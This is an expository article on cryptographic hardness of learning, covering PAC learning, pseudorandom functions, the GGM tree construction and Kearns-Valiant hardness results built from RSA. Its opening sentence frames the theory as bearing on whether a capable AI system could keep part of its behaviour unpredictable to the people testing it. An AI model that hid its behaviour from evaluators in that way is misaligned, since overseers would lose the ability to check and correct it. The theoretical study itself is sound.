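# Cryptographic hardness of learning as a limit on predicting a more capable system

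## What it means to learn, to predict and to look random

Cryptographic hardness of learning is a body of results in theoretical computer science about functions that a small circuit computes quickly but that no efficient algorithm can learn to predict from examples. Cryptographers look for functions whose outputs reveal nothing useful to an eavesdropper. Learning theorists ask which rules an algorithm can learn from examples in a reasonable time, a programme that Leslie Valiant began in 1984. A function that suits the cryptographer's purpose is hard to learn, and theorists have turned that observation into proofs. In AI safety, these proofs raise the question of whether a capable AI system could keep part of its behaviour unpredictable to the people who test it.

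The basic setting has an observed system and an observer. The system, which may be any machine or model, turns inputs into outputs. The observer is an algorithm that receives some of those outputs and has to predict the others. We can assume with little loss of generality that inputs are strings of n bits and that the output is a single bit, since a longer output can be treated as several one-bit functions. Whether the observer can succeed depends on what function the system might be computing, how the examples arrive, what counts as success and how long the observer may run.

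### Learning from examples

Valiant's probably approximately correct (PAC) model defines learning formally, and Servedio (2025) gives the standard definition in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*. The learner knows a class C of functions that contains the target function f. Each example is a pair (x, f(x)), with x drawn independently from an unknown probability distribution D over inputs. The learner uses these examples to produce a hypothesis h, its rule for predicting f. The error of h is the probability that h(x) differs from f(x) on a new input drawn from D. An algorithm PAC-learns C if, for every f in C, every D and every ε and δ between 0 and 1, it outputs with probability at least 1 − δ a hypothesis whose error is at most ε.

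The error parameter ε allows for corner cases too rare to appear in a sample of reasonable size, and the confidence parameter δ allows for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative. PAC learning therefore guarantees nothing about any particular rare input. A hypothesis that fails on one input in a billion still meets the requirement at ε = 1%, even if that input is important.

An algorithm is efficient if its running time is at most a polynomial in the size of the problem. For a PAC learner, the polynomial may also involve 1/ε and 1/δ. On 100-bit inputs, an algorithm that takes n³ steps finishes in a million steps, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30.

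Boolean conjunctions, rules such as "bit 1 is on and bit 3 is off", have a simple and efficient PAC learner. For inputs of n bits, the learner starts with a rule containing all 2n possible conditions, so it requires every bit to be both on and off. For each positive example, meaning an input with output 1, it deletes every condition that the input violates. With n = 4 and the positive example 1100, it deletes "bit 1 is off", "bit 2 is off", "bit 3 is on" and "bit 4 is on". It never deletes a condition that belongs to the target rule, because every positive example satisfies it. After enough examples, the remaining rule agrees with all of them.

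An observer might accept an error rate much higher than 1%. Kearns and Valiant's *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* defines weak learning, in which the hypothesis only has to beat a coin toss by 1/p(n) for some polynomial p. On 100-bit inputs, with p(n) = n, being right 51% of the time is enough. Kearns and Valiant measure the error separately on inputs with output 1 and inputs with output 0, so that a learner gains nothing by always answering "no" when most answers are "no". They set the bar this low to get the strongest negative results. If a class resists even weak learning, an observer can do practically no better than guess.

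Boosting, a technique that Robert Schapire introduced in 1990, can turn a weak learner into an accurate one. It trains many slightly useful rules on differently weighted versions of the data and combines them into one accurate rule. This requires a weak learner that works for every distribution, which can be much harder to find than one that works for a single distribution. One example is the class of monotone functions, in which switching an input bit from 0 to 1 never switches the output from 1 to 0. When all inputs are equally likely, an efficient algorithm does better than random guessing by a margin of order 1/n on every monotone function. Servedio notes that for arbitrary distributions, a purely information-theoretic argument rules out any such algorithm that runs in less than exponential time.

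A membership query lets the observer choose an input and get the function's value there, instead of taking whatever examples come. How much this helps depends on the class of functions, but it can help enormously. Suppose the output depends on only 10 of 1,000 input bits and the observer does not know which. From uniformly random examples, the fastest known algorithm takes roughly n^(0.6k) steps for k relevant bits out of n, or about 10^18 here. With queries, the observer can start with two inputs that give different outputs and repeatedly halve the set of bits on which they differ, keeping a pair whose outputs still differ. After about ten queries, the pair differs in a single bit, which must be relevant. Once the observer has found all ten relevant bits, it can learn the function by querying each of their 1,024 settings. A proof that some class is unlearnable from random examples therefore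 leaves open whether an observer with queries would do better. Neither kind of observer can predict pseudorandom functions, which look random to anyone without a short secret key.

Some early hardness results could mislead because they restrict the form of the hypothesis. Leonard Pitt and Valiant showed that learning functions that are an OR of three conjunctions is intractable if the hypothesis must also be an OR of three conjunctions. They turn a graph into a set of examples: one positive example per vertex, with a 0 only at that vertex's position, and one negative example per edge, with 0s only at the positions of its two endpoints. An OR of three conjunctions fits these examples exactly when the graph can be coloured with three colours so that no edge joins two vertices of the same colour. An efficient learner would therefore solve this colouring problem efficiently, and hardly anyone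 expects an efficient algorithm for it to exist.

Yet the same functions are easy to predict. Multiplying out the brackets turns an OR of three conjunctions into an AND of clauses, each with at most three conditions joined by OR. There are at most (2n)³ such clauses, or eight million for n = 100. If the learner treats every possible clause as a new input bit, the function becomes a conjunction of those bits, which the elimination method can learn. The problem was intractable because the answer had to be written as an OR of three conjunctions, which an observer who only wants predictions doesn't need.

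Only representation-independent hardness limits such an observer. This hardness holds whatever form the hypothesis takes, provided the hypothesis can be evaluated efficiently. Without that condition, a learner could offer as its "hypothesis" the stored examples plus an instruction to search through all candidates, which would postpone the infeasible computation until it had to make a prediction.

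### Enough data and enough time

How many examples does an observer need? For a finite class there is a short answer, which Servedio states for any algorithm that always finds a hypothesis consistent with the sample. Call a hypothesis bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If the hypotheses come from a set H, the chance that any bad one survives all m examples is at most |H| · e^(−εm). That falls to δ once

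m = (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

For conjunctions on 100 bits, |H| is 3^100, because each bit can be required to be on, required to be off, or left out. At 1% error and 99% confidence, the formula gives about 11,400 examples. The elimination method checks each example against 200 conditions, which takes about two million steps.

A much richer class consists of all circuits of 1,000 two-input gates on 100 input bits. Each gate draws its two inputs from 1,100 possible sources, the 100 input bits and the 1,000 gates. Specifying both sources takes about 20.2 bits, 10.1 for each, and specifying which of the 16 possible two-input functions the gate computes takes 4 more. At 24.2 bits per gate, a circuit takes about 24,200 bits to describe, so the class contains at most about 2^24,200 circuits. The natural logarithm of that number is about 16,800, and dividing by ε = 0.01 gives roughly 1.7 million examples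 for 1% error at 99% confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% adds fewer than a thousand examples.

A dataset of 1.7 million labelled examples is small by modern standards. Examples therefore carry enough information to learn any function with a small circuit, because the number needed grows in proportion to the length of the circuit's description. A more refined measure, the VC dimension (after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), leads to the same conclusion and also covers infinite classes. The VC dimension of a class is the size of the largest set of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Rules of the form "output 1 if x is at least t", for a number x, have VC dimension 1, because a single point can get either label but no threshold gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. Up to constant factors, the VC dimension determines how many examples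 PAC learning requires. Producing every labelling of d inputs takes 2^d different functions, so the VC dimension of the 1,000-gate circuits cannot exceed about 24,200.

Counting the circuits does not provide a way to find a consistent one. The obvious method is to try the candidates one by one, but 2^24,200 is a number with nearly 7,300 digits, and no conceivable computer could test a noticeable fraction of that many circuits. So an observer can have enough data to single out an excellent prediction rule and still be unable to find it. The cryptographic results all concern this gap between the amount of data needed and the running time needed.

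A search can be easy even when the list of candidates is huge. A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are on. With 100 input bits there are 2^100 possible subsets, and the outputs look patternless to anybody who checks the bits singly or in small groups. But each example is a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown subset, so Gaussian elimination, the standard method for simultaneous equations, finds a consistent subset in about a million steps. If random noise flips a fixed share of the outputs, Gaussian elimination fails, and the best known algorithm for n input bits takes time of about 2^(n/log n), up to a constant factor in the exponent. Nobody has proved that the noisy problem has no fast algorithm. Calling a class of functions hard to learn therefore requires grounds for thinking that no fast method exists, and cryptographers have spent decades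 looking for such grounds.

### Functions that are hard to invert

Cryptographic definitions tolerate negligible failures. A quantity that depends on n is negligible if, for every constant c, it is below 1/n^c once n is large enough. Goldwasser, Moraitaki and Pulling (2026), in *Crypto Basics 1*, give 2^(−n) and n^(−log n) as examples; 1/n^100 does not qualify. This definition fits with that of efficiency because an observer who makes polynomially many attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has only a negligible chance overall. Negligibility and efficiency both describe behavior as n grows, so these definitions alone imply nothing about a system of one particular size.

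A one-way function f is easy to compute and hard to invert. An efficient algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but given f(x) for a random x, every efficient algorithm, even a randomized one, has only a negligible chance of finding an input that maps to f(x). An observer with unlimited time could find one by trying every x, so f(x) contains the necessary information, but extracting it takes too long.

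Squaring modulo a product of two primes, a function due to Michael Rabin, is a good candidate because we can see why it is hard to invert. Let N = 7 × 11 = 77 and x = 9. Then x² = 81, which leaves remainder 4 after division by 77. The number 4 has four square roots modulo 77, namely 2, 9, 68 and 75. Suppose somebody with a machine that extracts square roots picks 9 at random, enters 4 and gets back 2. The difference 9 − 2 = 7 shares a factor with 77, so they have factored N. The input is 4 whichever of the four roots they started from, so the machine returns a useful root half of the time. Hence inverting the function is as hard as factoring N. Factoring 77 is trivial, but nobody has published an efficient way to factor a product of two primes of several hundred digits each on an ordinary computer. Whoever chose the primes can take roots easily, which makes squaring modulo N a trapdoor function,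 meaning one that is hard to invert without a secret piece of information.

The belief that factoring is hard has recently come into some doubt. Infobae's *Científico cree casi seguro que laboratorios de IA guardan hallazgos* (2026) reported in late November that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson had heard rumours of a fast factoring method at an AI laboratory. Aaronson later stressed that these were only rumours, and nobody had publicly demonstrated a practical attack on RSA, the best-known encryption system that depends on factoring. Other candidate one-way functions do not involve factoring. One takes a list of n random numbers and a secret subset of them, and outputs the list together with the subset's sum modulo a power of 2. Inverting it means finding a subset with that sum.

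### Looking random

Computational indistinguishability connects prediction with randomness. A test is an algorithm that reads a string and outputs 0 or 1. Two sources of strings are computationally indistinguishable if, for every efficient test, the probability of outputting 1 differs only negligibly between them. A fair coin and a coin that lands heads 51% of the time are distinguishable, because counting heads over tens of thousands of tosses tells them apart.

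A pseudorandom generator is an efficient, deterministic program that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. If it stretches 128 bits into 256, it can produce at most 2^128 of the 2^256 possible strings, or one in 2^128. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed to check whether a given string was one of them. The generator's output is therefore far from random, and it looks random only to observers with limited computing time.

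One could also define a generator as pseudorandom if no efficient algorithm, given the first bits of its output, guesses the next one with more than a negligible advantage over a coin toss. The two definitions are equivalent. In one direction, a successful predictor serves as a test, since we can run it on the string and check whether its guess was right. For the other direction, Goldwasser and colleagues use a hybrid argument. Suppose a test tells the generator's m-bit output from random bits with advantage α. Consider m + 1 sources, numbered 0 to m, where source j takes j bits from the generator and fills in the rest at random. Source 0 is purely random and source m is pure generator output, so the test's probability of accepting changes by α between them. It must therefore change by at least α/m between some pair of neighbouring sources.

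That step yields a predictor for bit j. The predictor runs the test on the j − 1 bits already seen, followed by a coin toss in place of bit j and random bits after it. If the test outputs "generator", the predictor outputs the coin toss, and otherwise it outputs the opposite bit. The prediction is right with probability at least 1/2 + α/m. For an advantage of 10% on 1,000-bit strings, this is 50.01%. That edge is small but not negligible, which is all weak learning requires. So a string passes every efficient test exactly when nobody can efficiently predict its next bit.

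### Why the results need an unproved assumption

No one has an unconditional proof that some small circuits are unlearnable. Such a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient algorithm can decide. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that an efficient algorithm can check, as one can check that a proposed delivery route stays within a given distance. P equals NP if every problem whose answers can be checked efficiently can also be solved efficiently.

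If P = NP, the observer can efficiently find a 1,000-gate circuit that agrees with all 1.7 million of its examples. Whether such a circuit exists is an NP question, because a proposed circuit can be checked efficiently by running it on the examples. It is still an NP question if the circuit's description must begin with particular bits. The observer can therefore ask whether a matching circuit has a description that begins with 0, set the first bit accordingly, and do the same for each later bit. After some 24,200 questions, it has a complete circuit. By the counting argument, that circuit has an error of at most 1%, with 99% confidence. The same method works for every class of polynomial-size circuits. A proof that some such class cannot be learned efficiently would therefore also prove that P ≠ NP, which no one has proved.

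Most specialists believe that P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence in it at 96% on 24 November. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger and widely used conjecture about how slow algorithms for NP problems must be. He then raised it by a point when AI systems proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. Neither result settles whether P ≠ NP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* noted in December that the Clay Mathematics Institute still lists the question as unsolved.

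Cryptography needs more than a proof that P ≠ NP. Such a proof would mean that every efficient algorithm for an NP-complete problem (one of the hardest in NP) fails on some inputs, but those inputs might never arise in practice. For example, finding a subset of numbers with a given sum is NP-complete, but it might still be easy for numbers picked at random, and a one-way function must be hard to invert on random inputs. The existence of one-way functions implies P ≠ NP, but whether the converse holds is unknown. The complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo gave the name Pessiland to the possible world in which some problems are hard on typical inputs but one-way functions don't exist. In Pessiland, nobody could efficiently generate a hard problem together with its solution. Building a function that its builder can compute and others cannot predict requires that ability, so the results on unlearnable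 circuits assume that one-way functions exist, or something more specific, such as that factoring is hard.

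## Why a small pseudorandom function defeats every efficient predictor

If one-way functions exist, then some small circuits are unpredictable to every efficient observer, including one that chooses its own test inputs. Cryptographers prove this by turning a one-way function into a pseudorandom generator, and then turning the generator into a pseudorandom function. An efficient algorithm that learned to predict such a function could distinguish it from a random function, which is impossible by the definition of pseudorandomness.

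### From a one-way function to a generator

A one-way function hides its input as a whole but may still reveal much of it. In an example from Goldwasser and colleagues, if f is one-way, then so is the function that maps (x, b) to (f(x), b), even though b appears in the output unchanged. A generator needs at least one bit that the output hides completely.

Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin found such a bit for every one-way function. They publish f(x) together with a random string r as long as x. The hidden bit is the parity of the bits of x at the positions where r has a 1. Anyone who knows x can compute it easily, but an efficient observer who sees only f(x) and r can guess it with at most a negligible advantage over a coin toss.

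A good predictor of this bit would reveal x. Suppose that, for a given x, a predictor is right for every r. Given the string r with a single 1 at position i, it returns bit i of x, so n calls recover x and invert f. Now suppose it is right for only 90% of the strings r. We can pick r at random and call the predictor twice, once with r and once with position i of r flipped. Both answers are right at least 80% of the time, and when they are, they differ exactly when bit i of x is 1. Repeating this with new random strings and taking the majority result gives bit i almost certainly. Goldreich and Levin's full proof also covers predictors that are only slightly better than chance, for which this simple version fails.

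We can build a generator from f if f is one-to-one and its outputs are as long as its inputs. The seed is x and r, which have 2n bits in total, and the output is f(x), r and the hidden bit, which have 2n + 1. Since f only shuffles the n-bit strings, f(x) is as random as x. The first 2n bits are then truly random, and no efficient algorithm can predict the last bit from them. Because next-bit prediction and general tests are equivalent, the whole string is pseudorandom. To get more output, we keep the extra bit, use the other 2n bits as the next seed and repeat. After 4n rounds, the output is twice as long as the original seed.

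Many candidate one-way functions are not one-to-one. Squaring modulo 77, for example, sends four different numbers to 4. Such a function f can output some strings often and others never, so f(x) may not look random. Johan Håstad, Impagliazzo, Levin and Michael Luby solved this problem in a 1999 paper. Roughly speaking, they run f on many independent inputs and use random hash functions to smooth out the unevenness. The seed becomes much longer, but only by a polynomial factor. Any one-way function is therefore enough to build a pseudorandom generator.

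### The tree construction

A generator has to write out its whole output, so its running time limits the output's length. A function on 128-bit inputs has 2^128 values, and an observer may ask for any of them. Bogdanov and Rosen's *Pseudorandom Functions* gives the standard definition for this case, which uses a family of functions F_s, one for each key s. Computing F_s(x) from s and x must be efficient. A test can request the function's value at any input and can choose each input based on earlier answers. Every efficient test must output 1 with almost the same probability whether the function is F_s with a random secret key or a truly random function, whose values are all independent. The definition needs a family because a program with any single fixed function built in can predict that function.

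Alan Turing had the idea in 1950, in a passage that Bogdanov and Rosen quote. He had put a small program on a computer in Manchester that took one sixteen-digit number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the output for an untried number.

Making a function that looks random and is also efficient to compute is hard, though either property alone is easy to achieve. A truly random function from 128-bit inputs to single bits requires a table of 2^128 bits. One could instead pick 2^128 functions at random and number them, so that each had a 128-bit key. This family would almost certainly look random, but no small circuit would compute it.

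Lenore Blum, Manuel Blum and Michael Shub came close to a pseudorandom function with a generator whose output is exponentially long and whose secret seed lets its holder compute any bit directly, but they proved only that a block of consecutive bits looks random. In *How to Construct Random Functions*, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali (1983) pointed out that an observer who saw one block at the start and another very far along might be able to compute all the other bits. Their own construction, published in a journal in 1986, rules this out.

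The construction starts from a generator G that turns n bits into 2n. Write G₀(s) for the left half of its output on the seed s and G₁(s) for the right half. For 3-bit inputs, put the key s at the root of a binary tree. Apply G to s, and write the left half of the result in the left child and the right half in the right child. Do the same for each child to get four strings on the second level, and once more to get eight strings on the third. Each 3-bit input then describes a path from the root, on which 0 means left and 1 means right, and the function's value is the string at the end of the path. The input 010 goes left, right, left, so

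F_s(010) = G₀(G₁(G₀(s))).

We can follow this with 2-bit strings, which are far too short to be secure. Suppose the key is 10, and G(10) = 0111, G(01) = 0011 and G(11) = 0010. Going left from the root gives 01, the left half of 0111. Going right from there gives 11, the right half of 0011. Going left again gives 00, the left half of 0010, so the function's value at 010 is 00. Its value at 011 is 10, the right half of 0010.

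Filling in the whole tree takes seven applications of G, but computing a single value takes only three. With 128-bit inputs, the tree has 2^128 leaves, but a single value takes only 128 applications, so nobody has to store the tree. If a circuit of 50,000 gates computes G, a circuit of about 6.4 million gates computes the function. To get a function with one-bit outputs, we keep only the first bit of each leaf.

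### Why the tree looks random

The proof of security is another hybrid argument, this time over the levels of the tree. For 3-bit inputs, consider four ways of filling it:

- In version 0, only the root is random, and G determines everything below it. This is the pseudorandom function.
- In version 1, the two strings on the first level are random and independent, and G determines everything below them.
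- In version 2, the four strings on the second level are random and independent, and G determines the leaves.
- In version 3, all eight leaves are random and independent. This is a truly random function.

Suppose that a test distinguishes version 0 from version 3 with advantage α. It must then distinguish some pair of neighbouring versions with advantage at least α/3. Say these are versions 1 and 2. Both compute the leaves from the second level in the same way, so they differ only in the four strings on that level. In version 1, these strings are the halves of two outputs of G on random seeds, while in version 2 they are random.

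We can therefore use the test to attack G. Suppose we have two strings of 2n bits each, either both outputs of G or both random. We cut them in half, write the halves on the second level, compute the leaves and run the test. This distinguishes the two cases with advantage α/3. Replacing the two strings one at a time gives an advantage of at least α/6 on a single string. If G is secure, this advantage is negligible, so α is too.

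For 128-bit inputs, the last level comes from 2^127 outputs of G, and dividing α by that number would make the result useless. Goldreich and colleagues avoid this by generating a node's value only when a query first reaches it and storing it for later queries. A test that makes q queries reaches at most q nodes on any level, so the loss per level is a factor of q. If no test of comparable running time has an advantage above ε against the generator, then no test with q queries has an advantage above kqε against the function on k-bit inputs. Stanford's *The Goldreich-Goldwasser-Micali Construction* states the same bound.

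With 128-bit inputs and 2^40 queries (about a trillion), the factor kq is 2^47. If the best advantage against the generator is 2^(−80), the function is secure up to an advantage of 2^(−33), or about one in eight billion. If it is 2^(−40), the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing. The proof also loses running time. When Bogdanov and Rosen measure time by circuit size, a generator that resists circuits of size t gives a function that provably resists tests only up to a size of about the square root of t/k. They attribute this to the simple way their circuit tracks earlier queries, and note that other models of computation lose less. These losses weaken the proof's guarantee but do not by themselves provide a way to attack the function. As n grows, they make no difference, because kq is only polynomial.

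### Turning a learner into a test

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) drew the consequence for learning the year after the memo by Goldreich and colleagues. Suppose an efficient algorithm learns to predict F_s. We can use it to test whether an unknown function is F_s for a random key or truly random. We run the learner, supplying the unknown function's values wherever it needs them. We then draw new inputs at random, have it predict the function's values on them, and count the correct predictions. If enough are correct, we declare the function pseudorandom. Otherwise, we declare it random.

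If the function is F_s, the learner predicts well by assumption. If the function is truly random, its value at a new input is equally likely to be 0 or 1, independent of everything the learner has seen, so any prediction has exactly a 50% chance of being right, however much computation the learner uses.

A learner that is right 55% of the time on F_s should get about 1,100 of 2,000 new inputs right, compared with about 1,000 on a random function. The standard deviation is about 22 in both cases. A test can therefore call the function pseudorandom if the learner gets more than 1,050 right (52.5%), a threshold more than two standard deviations from either average. This test mistakes a random function for a pseudorandom one a little over 1% of the time, and makes the opposite mistake about equally often. Its advantage is more than 97 percentage points, but a pseudorandom function allows only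 a negligible advantage.

The learner must not have already queried the new inputs, because it could remember their values. This restriction hardly matters for 128-bit inputs, because after a million queries the chance that the learner has queried any of the 2,000 test inputs is below one in 10^29.

The argument also rules out weak learning. A learner with 50.1% accuracy has a margin over a coin toss that is 50 times smaller, so we need 2,500 times as many test inputs, or five million, for the same error rates. In general, a margin of 1/p(n) requires on the order of p(n)² test inputs, which is still polynomial. Bogdanov and Rosen use only one new input and accept if the learner predicts its output correctly. A learner that beats a coin toss by ε and runs for t steps then gives a test with an advantage of at least ε − t/2^k. If ε is at least one over a polynomial, this advantage is larger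 than a pseudorandom function allows.

An efficient learner must also fail on all but a negligible fraction of keys. Suppose it reaches 55% accuracy for one key in 1,000 and fails for the rest. With 10,000 new inputs and the same 52.5% threshold, a random function passes less than once in a million trials, while the pseudorandom function passes about once in a thousand because of the keys on which the learner succeeds. If this difference of about 0.001 persists as n grows, it isn't negligible, and the test distinguishes the two functions, which contradicts pseudorandomness.

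Kearns and Valiant state that if a one-way function exists, then for some polynomial p(n), no efficient algorithm can learn the class of circuits with n inputs and at most p(n) gates. By the counting formula, about 9,300 examples are enough for 1% error at 99% confidence when the key has 128 bits. But a machine that checked 10^18 keys per second would need about ten trillion years to try them all, and a substantially faster method would be an attack on the function.

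Cryptographers spend much of their time looking for such attacks. Message authentication, for example, relies on unpredictability. A sender attaches the tag F_s(m) to a message m, and a receiver with the same key recomputes the tag to detect forgeries. Anyone who could predict the tag for a new message could forge that message. Some attacks on older ciphers are recognisably learning algorithms. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US cipher from the 1970s, has a 56-bit key. Bogdanov and Rosen describe one attack that learns the key from about 2^43 examples by looking for linear relations between input and output bits. Another uses 2^47 queries and compares the outputs of inputs that differ in chosen positions. Both need far fewer steps than trying all 2^56 keys. Bogdanov and Rosen report no significant weakness in DES's successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard, which has keys of at least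 128 bits.

### Why more freedom does not help the learner

Membership queries do not help the learner, because the definition of a pseudorandom function already lets the test choose inputs. Whenever the learner makes a query, the test makes the same query and passes on the answer. According to Bogdanov and Rosen, the tree construction even resists observers with quantum computers that query many inputs in superposition, provided that the generator resists quantum attack.

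Goldreich and colleagues also considered an observer that chooses the input it is judged on. After querying the function, the observer names any input it has not yet tried. It then sees either the function's true value there or a random string, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. They proved that a family defeats every efficient observer in this game exactly when it passes every efficient test. A PAC learner has to predict well on average over a distribution, whereas this observer can search for the input where prediction is easiest, and it still cannot do noticeably better than guessing against such a family.

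Valiant's argument works even for the uniform distribution, under which every input is equally likely, so the hardness does not depend on an awkward distribution of inputs. Other hardness results can depend on one, because a PAC learner must cope with every distribution. In *Cryptographic Hardness of Distribution-specific Learning*, Kharitonov criticizes several of these results because their examples follow distributions built around an encryption scheme. Kharitonov also notes that Valiant's result was for years the only hardness result for any natural distribution.

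Some input distributions make prediction easy. If only 1,000 different inputs occur with noticeable frequency, for example, the observer can store their values and look them up. But the argument still holds for any distribution that we can sample efficiently and that rarely repeats inputs, because the value at an unseen input looks like a fresh coin toss.

The form of the learner's rule makes no difference either. Switching to a richer type of hypothesis made it easy to predict an OR of three conjunctions, but it doesn't help with a pseudorandom function. The test only runs the learner's rule on new inputs and counts the correct answers, so the rule could be a formula, a neural network or a kind of program nobody has thought of. Kharitonov doesn't require the learner to write down a rule. In his version, the algorithm can see any number of examples and make any number of queries, then receives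 one new input and outputs a single guess. The argument needs only that the whole procedure runs in polynomial time.

Bogdanov and Rosen list several classes of functions that are too simple to contain pseudorandom functions, because efficient algorithms can learn them. The tree construction shows that polynomial-size circuits can compute pseudorandom functions, but it does not establish how simple an unpredictable function can be.

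### Unpredictable decisions with predictable frequencies

Suppose a customer-service system decides, for each message it receives, whether to offer the sender a discount. It encodes the message as a string of 1,000 bits, computes F_s of that string with a secret key, and offers the discount if the first bit of the result is 1. The observer can see messages and decisions but not the key. It may have seen a million earlier decisions and written many of the messages itself.

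No efficient observer can predict the decision on a new message with more than a negligible advantage over a coin toss, even after seeing the decisions on similar messages. If two messages differ in a single character, their paths through the tree separate at the first bit that differs and pass through different strings from there on, so the two decisions look to the observer like independent coin tosses.

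The observer can still predict a lot about the decisions as a group. Out of 10,000 new and distinct messages, between 4,900 and 5,100 will get a discount about 95% of the time. Fair coin tosses would give the same result, and a pseudorandom function must come close to it, because otherwise an efficient observer could tell the two apart by counting. The same reasoning applies to any large group of messages that the observer can pick out without the key. For example, about half of the messages in French will get the discount, and so will about half of those that mention a refund. The company's accountant could therefore forecast the total cost of the discounts quite accurately without being able to say who will get one. The observer can also predict that a repeated message will get the same decision, because the function is deterministic.

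*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) gives a general method for arriving at such frequencies. Its algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it computes for longer. The paper proves that if a fraction p of the statements in a sequence are true, and no efficient rule can pick out a subsequence with a different fraction, then the algorithm's probabilities for these statements converge to p. For example, if the digits of π have no pattern that an efficient rule can find, the algorithm will eventually assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit is a 7, well before it can compute that digit. The theorem doesn't specify how long this takes.

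The frequency can differ from one half. If the system offers a discount only when the first ten bits of F_s are all 0, about one message in 1,024 gets one. An observer who always predicts "no" is then right 99.9% of the time, which satisfies the PAC requirement at an error of 1%. But the observer has learned nothing about which messages get the discount, and no efficient observer can find a new message whose chance of getting one is noticeably better than 1 in 1,024. An observer who tries 1,000 different messages has a 38% chance of seeing no discounts.

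## How simple an unpredictable function can be

The tree construction produces small but deep circuits, because each run of the generator needs the previous run's result. Much simpler functions can also be unpredictable. Kearns and Valiant proved in 1989 (journal version 1994) that Boolean formulas, finite automata and very shallow circuits are hard to learn even weakly if certain problems in number theory are hard. They built their functions from public-key encryption.

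### The eavesdropper as a learner

Public-key encryption, which Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed in 1976, lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. Alice creates a trapdoor function, publishes a program that computes it and keeps the trapdoor to herself. Bob encrypts a message by running the program on it, and Alice uses the trapdoor to get the message back. Eve, an eavesdropper, sees the encrypted message (the ciphertext) and has the public program.

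Kearns and Valiant treat Eve as a learning algorithm whose target is the decryption function. She can encrypt any message she picks and record the ciphertext as the input and the message as the output, which gives her a correct example of decryption. She can make as many examples as she has time for. If she could learn from them to decrypt new ciphertexts, she could read Bob's mail. So if the encryption system is secure, nobody can efficiently learn its decryption function from random examples, even though a small circuit containing the trapdoor computes it.

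The learning problem is fair because the small circuit gives Eve a short rule to find. Kearns and Valiant contrast this with the one-time pad, in which Alice and Bob share a table of random bits as long as all their messages combined. Eve can't learn anything there either, but in that case there is no short rule for her to find.

### Decrypting with a list of powers

RSA, the encryption system of Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, uses powers modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes p and q. Alice publishes N and an exponent e that shares no factor with (p − 1)(q − 1) other than 1. The ciphertext of a message x is x^e modulo N. Because Alice knows p and q, she can compute an exponent d such that d × e leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). Raising the ciphertext to the power d modulo N gives back x.

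With p = 5 and q = 11, N is 55 and (p − 1)(q − 1) is 40. Alice can choose e = 3 and d = 27, since 3 × 27 = 81 = 2 × 40 + 1. To send the message 8, Bob computes 8³ = 512, which is 17 modulo 55. Alice now needs 17^27 modulo 55. She squares repeatedly and gets

17, 14, 31, 26, 16,

which are 17 to the powers 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Since 27 = 1 + 2 + 8 + 16, she multiplies 17, 14, 26 and 16 and skips 31. Modulo 55, 17 × 14 is 18, 18 × 26 is 28, and 28 × 16 is 8, which was Bob's message.

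The squarings make this circuit deep because each one uses the result of the previous one. If N has 2,048 bits, there are about 2,000 squarings in a row. The multiplications at the end can run in parallel. Working modulo 55, one part of the circuit can compute 17 × 14 = 18 while another computes 26 × 16 = 31, and a second round gives 18 × 31 = 8. Multiplying 2,000 numbers in pairs this way takes only 11 rounds.

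Kearns and Valiant therefore move the squarings out of the function and into its input. In their learning problem, each input is the list of repeated squares of a ciphertext, together with N and e, and the label is the last bit of the message. For the ciphertext 17, the full list is 17, 14, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, and the label is 0 because the message, 8, is even. Eve learns nothing new from the longer input, since anyone who has the ciphertext and N can do the squaring. Servedio quotes Dana Angluin's description of the squarings as "computationally onerous but cryptographically irrelevant". With primes of 1,024 bits each, one input is about 4.2 million bits long, but its length is still polynomial in the length of the primes.

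The remaining steps of decryption are to multiply a fixed selection of the listed numbers and output the last bit of the result. The exponent d determines the selection, so the secret is which numbers to multiply.

### Why predicting one bit breaks the system

A learner for this problem predicts only whether the message is even or odd, but Alexi, Chor, Goldreich and Schnorr proved that anyone who can do this reliably can also recover the whole message.

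Suppose Eve has a program that always finds the last bit of a message from its ciphertext, and she intercepts the ciphertext 17. She multiplies it by 2³ = 8 modulo 55 and gets 26, which is the ciphertext of twice the message. Doubling a number modulo 55 gives an even result if the number is below 27.5 and an odd result if it is above, because subtracting 55 changes even to odd. The program outputs "even" for 26, so the message is below 27.5. Eve then makes the ciphertexts of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 times the message. The program outputs even, odd, even, even and odd, and each output halves the possible range. After the last one, the message lies between 7.7 and 8.6, so it must be 8. For a 2,048-bit N, she would need to run the program about 2,000 times.

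This simple version fails if the program makes mistakes. Alexi and his co-authors found a method that works for any program whose accuracy exceeds one half by at least one over a polynomial. Predicting the last bit even that much better than chance is therefore as hard as decrypting the whole message.

Suppose an efficient algorithm weakly learns the decryption functions. Eve knows N and e, so she can encrypt random messages, list each ciphertext's repeated squares and label each list with the last bit of its message. From these examples, the algorithm learns a rule that predicts the last bit better than a coin toss by one over a polynomial. When Eve intercepts a ciphertext, she applies the rule to its repeated squares, and the method of Alexi and his co-authors recovers the message from these guesses. This would break RSA, so no such algorithm exists if RSA is secure.

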